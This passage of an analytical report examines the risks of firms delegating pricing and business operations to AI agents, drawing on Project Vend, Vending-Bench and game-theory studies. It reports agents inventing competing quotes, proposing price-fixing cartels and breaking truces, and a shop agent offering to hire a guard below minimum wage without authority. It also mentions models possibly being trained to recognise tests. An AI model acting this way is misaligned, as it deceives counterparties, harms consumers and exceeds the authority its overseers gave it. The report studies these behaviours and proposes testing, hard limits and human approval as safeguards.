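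A firm might also find a harmful prompt by accident. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026), an automatic process rewrote prompts to increase profit. The optimized agents kept prices high more steadily than agents with the standard prompt, and continued to do so in new markets. Their prompts included advice to keep a stable discount from the rival's price and avoid ties.

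Short runs can make long-run prices look too low or too high. In the market with four P-R-1 agents, attempts to raise prices failed until period 74, after which all four stayed at the limit. Against coin betting, P-R-1 gave up its high prices after about 200 periods. A 50-round experiment would have missed both changes. The D-S-25 and D-S-50 runs lasted 2,000 periods, but runs with a new decision every period lasted at most 300. For a shop that changes its prices once a day, 300 periods is still about ten months, long enough for customers to pay too much even if the high price later collapses.

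## What a firm and a market risk by delegating to such agents

Each agent in the pricing experiments repeatedly made one kind of decision. Running a business also means buying stock, bargaining with suppliers and dealing with complaints. Agents that have tried to do all of this have failed in opposite ways. Some gave money away to please customers, and others pursued profit through deception and price agreements.

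### Agents that ran a whole business

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the companies instructed the agent to make a profit by stocking popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent chose the products, set the prices and answered customers by chat, while people did the physical work.

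The shop lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes at a loss because it quoted prices without first looking up what the cubes cost. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. After a customer pointed this out, the agent announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

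In a second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs used newer models, better tools and revised instructions. Anthropic reported in December 2025 that weeks with a loss had largely disappeared. Many things changed at once, so the improvement has no single clear cause, but Anthropic counts fixed procedures among the most effective changes. One such procedure required the agent to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

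A second agent, acting as chief executive, helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but this agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic says they shared many blind spots. When an employee proposed fixing the price of a large onion order months in advance, neither agent objected. Another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

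Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which an agent starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a year. The agent's instructions are to do whatever it takes to maximise its final bank balance, which alone determines its score. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location and can send each other emails, goods and money.

The table's figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro come from Futurism, and those for the July 2026 tests come from TechFeed, a Japanese technology site.

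| Test | Model | Final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, average of five runs | Gemini 3 Pro | just under $5,500 |
| Alone, average of five runs | Claude Opus 4.6 | just over $8,000 |
| Alone, average of five runs | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| Arena, July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | about $7,400 |
| Arena, July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | about $7,000 |
| Arena, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | about $3,200 |

These agents were far less generous than the office shopkeeper. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented competing quotes when it bargained with suppliers and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs. The model wrote at one point that price fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, but later proposed setting price floors and dividing up products.

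The agents also broke their agreements. Reece (2026) quotes an account of a run in which all the agents bought drinks at $1.50 and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14, giving up one cent of a 65-cent margin to undercut everyone. Across all runs, Opus 5 broke 11 truces, Sol two and Kimi K3 one.

Misconduct varies between model releases. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 joined fewer price cartels than its predecessors and showed no sign of their deception, but also performed worse. Less than two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that deceptive bargaining had returned. When Fable 5 competed against GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, neither rival proposed fixing prices but Fable 5 did, and it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other simulations.

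A firm that picks the model with the highest simulated profit could therefore end up with one that breaks the law. But misconduct is only loosely linked to profit. Opus 5 broke the most truces in the July Arena and still finished behind Sol.

The shop and the simulation failed in opposite ways, but they differed too much to show why. The simulated agents were newer, had a more aggressive prompt and faced simulated customers, while the shopkeeper dealt with real people who wanted discounts. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful caused many of the shop's problems. That training could matter less when the prompt makes the bank balance the only goal.

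### How much firms already delegate

Real deployments of this kind have been small. By August 2025, Andon Labs was operating seven vending machines with more than 500 users and just over $14,000 in total sales, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Anthropic's shop expanded to New York and London and to the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where reporters found ways to get free goods. Both companies were studying their own systems, so these deployments are not independent evidence of how ordinary firms use agents.

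Chen, Hansen and Lu write in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* that price-setting agents are "already in production". But the field study they cite examined older pricing software at German petrol stations. It found that firms delegate pricing to algorithms, but didn't measure how many now use language models to do so. The evidence for the risks below therefore comes mainly from experiments.

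### Money left on the table

The ultimatum game measures how well a player bargains when it can make only one offer. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder either accepts or rejects the offer, in which case neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, and a proposer who expects this offers almost nothing. In experiments, people offer slightly more than 40% on average, and the most common offer is half.

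In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) gave this game to six models, with sums from $10 to $10,000. They asked each model about 50 times in each situation, both for an offer and for the lowest share it would accept.

| Model | Average share offered | Lowest share it would accept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
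| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

Two models gave away more than half on average. In their written explanations, many models treated rejection as the main danger and a generous offer as the safe choice. Mistral, for example, suggested keeping $1 of $10 and called this fair.

A proposer can lose money by offering too little as well as too much. Suppose a responder accepts any offer of at least $25 out of $100, so the proposer can keep at most $75. A proposer who offers $60 keeps $40, which is 47% less than the maximum, and one who offers $20 is rejected and gets nothing.

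Araujo and Uhlig measured losses by assuming that people want at least 25% of the sum and that an AI responder wants whatever the same model said it would accept. When Llama 3.3 70B played for itself against another AI, it gave up 96% of the possible gain because it offered nearly everything. When DeepSeek-R1 advised a person facing an AI, it gave up 100% because it recommended offering about 10%, less than the 13% to 27% it would have demanded as the responder, depending on the sum (own calculation from the published regressions).

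These losses depend on the assumed thresholds, and most of the models are small or old. But the DeepSeek result points to a mismatch between the model's offers and its own estimate of what a responder would accept, and making the model more generous or more selfish wouldn't fix that.

### A policy that depends on one sentence

In the ultimatum game, a small change in the prompt can also change the offer greatly. When the prompt began "You have $10", Llama 3.3 70B offered about 92% of the money. When it began "I have $10" and asked for advice, the model recommended offering about 20%. A firm that tested the model as an adviser and then let it act for itself would get almost the opposite policy.

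In the AI race, a persona sentence raised one model's Unsafe rate by 98 percentage points. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models and found that different models responded in opposite ways when given the same instruction to be rational. A firm that changes its model supplier but keeps its prompt could therefore unintentionally reverse the agent's behaviour.

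Chen and colleagues, however, describe tests in which GPT-4o, an older model, played bargaining and trust games. Persona instructions changed its average behaviour only modestly, and its choices still hardly responded to the payoffs. Sensitivity to personas thus depends on the model and the game, so the firm has to measure it for its own prompt.

### Predictable moves

A rival that knows a model's habits can exploit them, as in the matching-pennies experiment. If a firm uses a commercial model, the rival can buy access to the same checkpoint and run thousands of trial negotiations in advance, whereas it would have to learn a human manager's habits from past dealings.

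The competitor would still lack the firm's prompt and private data, which could change the agent's policy. But customers can learn by trial and error too. Anthropic's employees discovered that the shopkeeper gave discounts when asked, and kept asking. If the same agent ran a thousand shops, a trick that worked in one would probably work in most of them.

### A good choice of model in one game can be a bad one in another

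Firms can't avoid these problems just by buying the model with the best overall score. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) played ten open-weight models against each other in five games, 300 times per pairing. The table shows four of the models' scores on a scale from 0 to 100. In the Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best policy is to bid exactly what the item is worth.

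| Model | Chicken | Cournot market | Stag hunt | Vickrey auction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 3B | 87.5 | 26.0 | 74.3 | 74.3 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 69.6 | 7.8 | 65.6 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.9 | 48.9 | 75.7 | 73.8 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 83.7 | 42.0 | 77.2 | 71.4 |

Llama 3.3 70B was the best of the ten models in the Cournot market but the second worst in chicken. The smallest Granite model was best in both chicken and the auction. In the fifth game, Colonel Blotto, where players divide troops among several battlefields, all ten scored between 48.5 and 50.6, so the choice of model hardly mattered.

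Models in the same family did not always play alike either. In chicken, Granite 8B refused to give way in 96% of rounds, while the 3B and 30B versions always gave way. A firm that upgraded from the 3B to the 8B version would have switched from one extreme policy to the other.

Mammadli and colleagues also tried to automate the choice with programs that pick a model for each round. The best was a simple one, Thompson sampling, which tries every model and increasingly favours those that have done well. In the Cournot market, it still did worse than the best single model. A program that used a language model to choose scored lowest in every game once costs were included.

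The study used small and medium-sized models that saw only the current round of each match. Larger models that remember earlier rounds might be more consistent across games, but that would need a separate test.

Asking a model how it would behave is a poor substitute for testing it. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with what they did.

A model's answers about itself predicted its behaviour less well than other models' answers about themselves did (0.24 against 0.35 on the study's scale). Frontier models were no better at predicting their own behaviour than smaller ones, and their answers tended to be flattering.

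### Ten firms and one model

Some risks appear only when many firms delegate to the same model. Suppose ten firms each face a decision that their agent gets wrong with probability 0.1. On average, one firm errs whichever models they use, but sharing a model changes how the errors are distributed (own calculation).

| Arrangement | Expected errors | No firm errs | At least five err | All ten err |
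|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten models with independent errors | 1 | 34.9% | 0.16% | 0.00000001% |
| Two independent models, five firms each | 1 | 81% | 19% | 1% |
| One model, all firms err together | 1 | 90% | 10% | 10% |

If ten firms each have a 10% chance of error, the chance that all ten err is one in ten billion when their errors are independent, but 10% when they all share one model. Splitting the firms evenly between two models with independent errors cuts that chance to 1%, but raises the chance that at least half the market errs from 10% to 19%, because an error in either model is now enough.

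If each error costs $1 million and affects nobody else, the expected loss is $1 million whether there are ten independent models, two or one. But errors can make each other worse, as when ten suppliers all run out of the same product and customers can't buy it elsewhere. If the harm grows with the square of the number of errors, and a single error causes one unit of harm, the expected harm is 1.9 units with ten independent models, 5.5 with two and 10 with one.

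Real agents would fall somewhere between full independence and complete agreement, but even a weak correlation can make it much more likely that they all err at once. If all ten firms shared one outcome a tenth of the time and erred independently otherwise, the chance that they all err would be about 1%, a hundred million times the chance under full independence.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives examples of such links among copies of a model. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents flooded a shared system with repeated requests, though it could process only a limited number of jobs. In one run, it accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests. This overcrowding resembles the El Farol problem.

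Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, because they will have different instructions and histories and won't all be Claude models. The examples come from its own tests, and it doesn't report how often similar failures occurred or how people would have done. The examples show that agents can share errors, but they don't provide a correlation for the ten-firm calculation.

Agents within one firm can also make the same errors. If an agent errs in 10% of its decisions and an independent checker misses 10% of those errors, 1% of the decisions are uncaught errors. If the checker is a copy of the agent with the same blind spots, that share can rise to 10%. The shop's chief executive was this kind of checker, and it approved the onion contract.

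Similarity between agents could also affect prices. Za and colleagues found that, in games, models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices matched their own as with a copy of themselves. If that carries over to pricing, sellers that use the same model may find it easier to keep prices high, even if they don't know which model their rivals use. Extending the finding to markets is only an inference.

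### When sameness helps

A uniform agent is useful where there is one right action. For example, a firm wants every branch to apply the same refund rules and every agent to refuse the same illegal deals. If their behavior varies in these cases, some customers get worse treatment than others.

Testing also takes less work when firms share a model. If a model completes 300 independent trials without breaking a rule, its true failure rate is probably below 1% (own calculation, at 95% confidence). That result applies to every firm that uses the same checkpoint and prompt in similar conditions. Testing ten different models to the same standard would take 3,000 trials. A single update can also reach every user, whether it corrects a fault or introduces one.

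Firms can therefore want agents that all comply with the rules but use different strategies. Consumers would be safer if sellers' agents all refused to discuss prices with rivals, and also if the agents disagreed about what to charge.

### What competition law covers and misses

Most competition law on coordinated prices requires proof of an agreement. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Using the same software is not in itself enough to violate it. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court ruled that hotels' separate licences for one pricing program did not restrain competition between the hotels.

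California's AB 325, which took effect in January 2026, prohibits using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It defines such an algorithm as any method that two or more persons use and that relies on competitors' data to influence a price or another commercial term. The law also prohibits coercing others into adopting the prices the algorithm recommends.

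California's AB 325 also makes cases easier to start. A plaintiff suing under the state's competition statute must make an agreement plausible but no longer has to present facts that tend to rule out independent action. A language model that reads rivals' prices on behalf of several sellers might fit the definition of a common pricing algorithm. But if nobody coerced anyone, the plaintiff would still have to show an agreement.

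Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers both agreements and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly coordinate without a formal agreement. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a firm can't escape liability on the grounds that an algorithm set its price. Firms may still adapt independently to what they see their rivals doing.

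The United Kingdom's Competition Act 1998 contains a similar prohibition. In 2016, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found that two online poster sellers had used repricing software to carry out a conventional agreement not to undercut each other.

Under these rules, Sol's proposal of a $2.15 price floor and its acceptance would look like an agreement if they had come from real firms. Sol's later price cut would not be a defence, because price fixing is generally illegal even if one party breaks the agreement. It is harder to say whether a court would attribute the agreement to firms that had told their agents only to make a profit.

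A rule that targets agreements can miss high prices that arise without one. In simulations described by Chen and colleagues, two GPT-4o agents drifted to the monopoly price, and sometimes above it, without communicating. In the pricing experiments, one agent kept its price high while another profited by undercutting it slightly. Consumers paid too much in both cases, although the agents had made no agreement.

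Matching prices alone would be a poor basis for a broader rule, because sellers with identical costs also match prices under fierce competition. Anthropic ran a pricing game with three to eight agents and describes them as colluding even without a private channel, because they matched prices to the penny through a public list. Distinguishing collusion from competition requires knowing how far the price was above cost, and Anthropic gives no price levels for the condition without a private channel.

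### Testing before and after deployment

A useful test matches the conditions of the job, including the prompt, the tools and a range of opponents besides copies of the agent.

Mammadli and colleagues needed about 150 runs per pairing before additional runs stopped revealing more differences between models, whereas ordinary question-and-answer benchmarks become fairly stable after about five. Five runs are also too few to catch rare failures reliably. A fault that occurs in 5% of runs has a 77% chance of not appearing in five runs, and a 0.05% chance of not appearing in 150 (own calculation).

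Predicting a model's behavior from a few tests could reduce the amount of testing needed. Za and colleagues used 5 to 10 scenarios to forecast how a model would behave in others, and their method explained 51% of the variation on average and 70% at best. This is accurate enough to decide where to test further, but not to replace testing.

Chen and colleagues propose that independent evaluators certify agents for a specific combination of model version, prompt, tools, type of business and decision rights. Changing the model, the prompt, the tools or the type of business would require a new test. Translating the prompt might also require one, since Huynh and colleagues found that the language of the prompt sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model. Developers could try to train models to recognise the tests, so Chen and colleagues suggest keeping many variants secret and treating deliberate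 evasion as a violation.

The researchers also propose retraining. In their simulations, a version of GPT-4o trained to maximise its own payoff settled at the monopoly price, while a version trained to give weight to a moral rule resisted stable collusion. A seller gains from high prices and has little reason to choose the second version, so a regulator or an insurer would probably have to require it. The evidence is the researchers' own proof of concept with one model.

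### Hard limits on actions

Ordinary software can reject certain actions whatever the agent decides. A minimum price equal to cost would have stopped the shop from selling metal cubes at a loss, and capping offers at half the sum would have prevented the most generous offers in the ultimatum game. In the second phase of Project Vend, the agent had no access to a payment interface, so it could not buy anything without a person.

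A limit enforced in software is more reliable than the same limit written in a prompt. The agent acting as the shop's chief executive announced that nothing should sell at a margin below 50%, but it could also approve exceptions and often treated customers leniently.

Limits work only for harm that someone can define in advance. Blocking messages between competing agents would prevent an explicit cartel like the one Sol proposed, but not a shared high price that agents reach by watching public prices. A maximum price would protect consumers from the most extreme results, but one set too low could prevent a reasonable increase when costs rise.

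### A mix of models

A firm can use one model to act and a different one to check its actions. This helps to the extent that their errors are independent, which the firm can test by giving both the same difficult cases and counting the mistakes they share.

A mix is harder to achieve across a whole market, because each firm chooses for itself and none bears all the losses from a shared failure. If one model earns more, every firm has a reason to buy it. In the simulated groups described earlier, about 80% of users ended up with the same combination of model and instruction.

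Mixing models also does not guarantee competitive prices. An equal mix of nine checkpoints was as diverse as people in the AI race game, but some mixed pairs of pricing agents still charged high prices. A regulator that only counted the models in a market could therefore miss this risk, because different models may behave alike, and copies of the same model may behave differently when given different prompts.

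### Human approval of unusual moves

A person can't check everything an agent does. According to TechFeed, a simulated year of running one vending machine on Vending-Bench 2 takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, or roughly 8 to 16 a day. If a person reviewed only the most unusual 2%, they would read 60 to 120 messages a year (own calculation), which is manageable for one machine but not for thousands.

An alarm that compares an agent with its own past will never go off if the agent has always followed the same harmful policy, for example a seller that charges the maximum price every day. Reviewers need an outside reference, such as the cost of the product, the price before the firm adopted the agent, or what a different model would do.

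Some moves should require human approval no matter how often they occur, including messages to competitors about prices, long-term contracts, sales below cost and hiring. When someone reported thefts from Anthropic's shop, the agent offered an employee $10 an hour, less than California's minimum wage, to provide security. The offer failed only because another employee noticed it and told the agent it had no authority to hire anyone.
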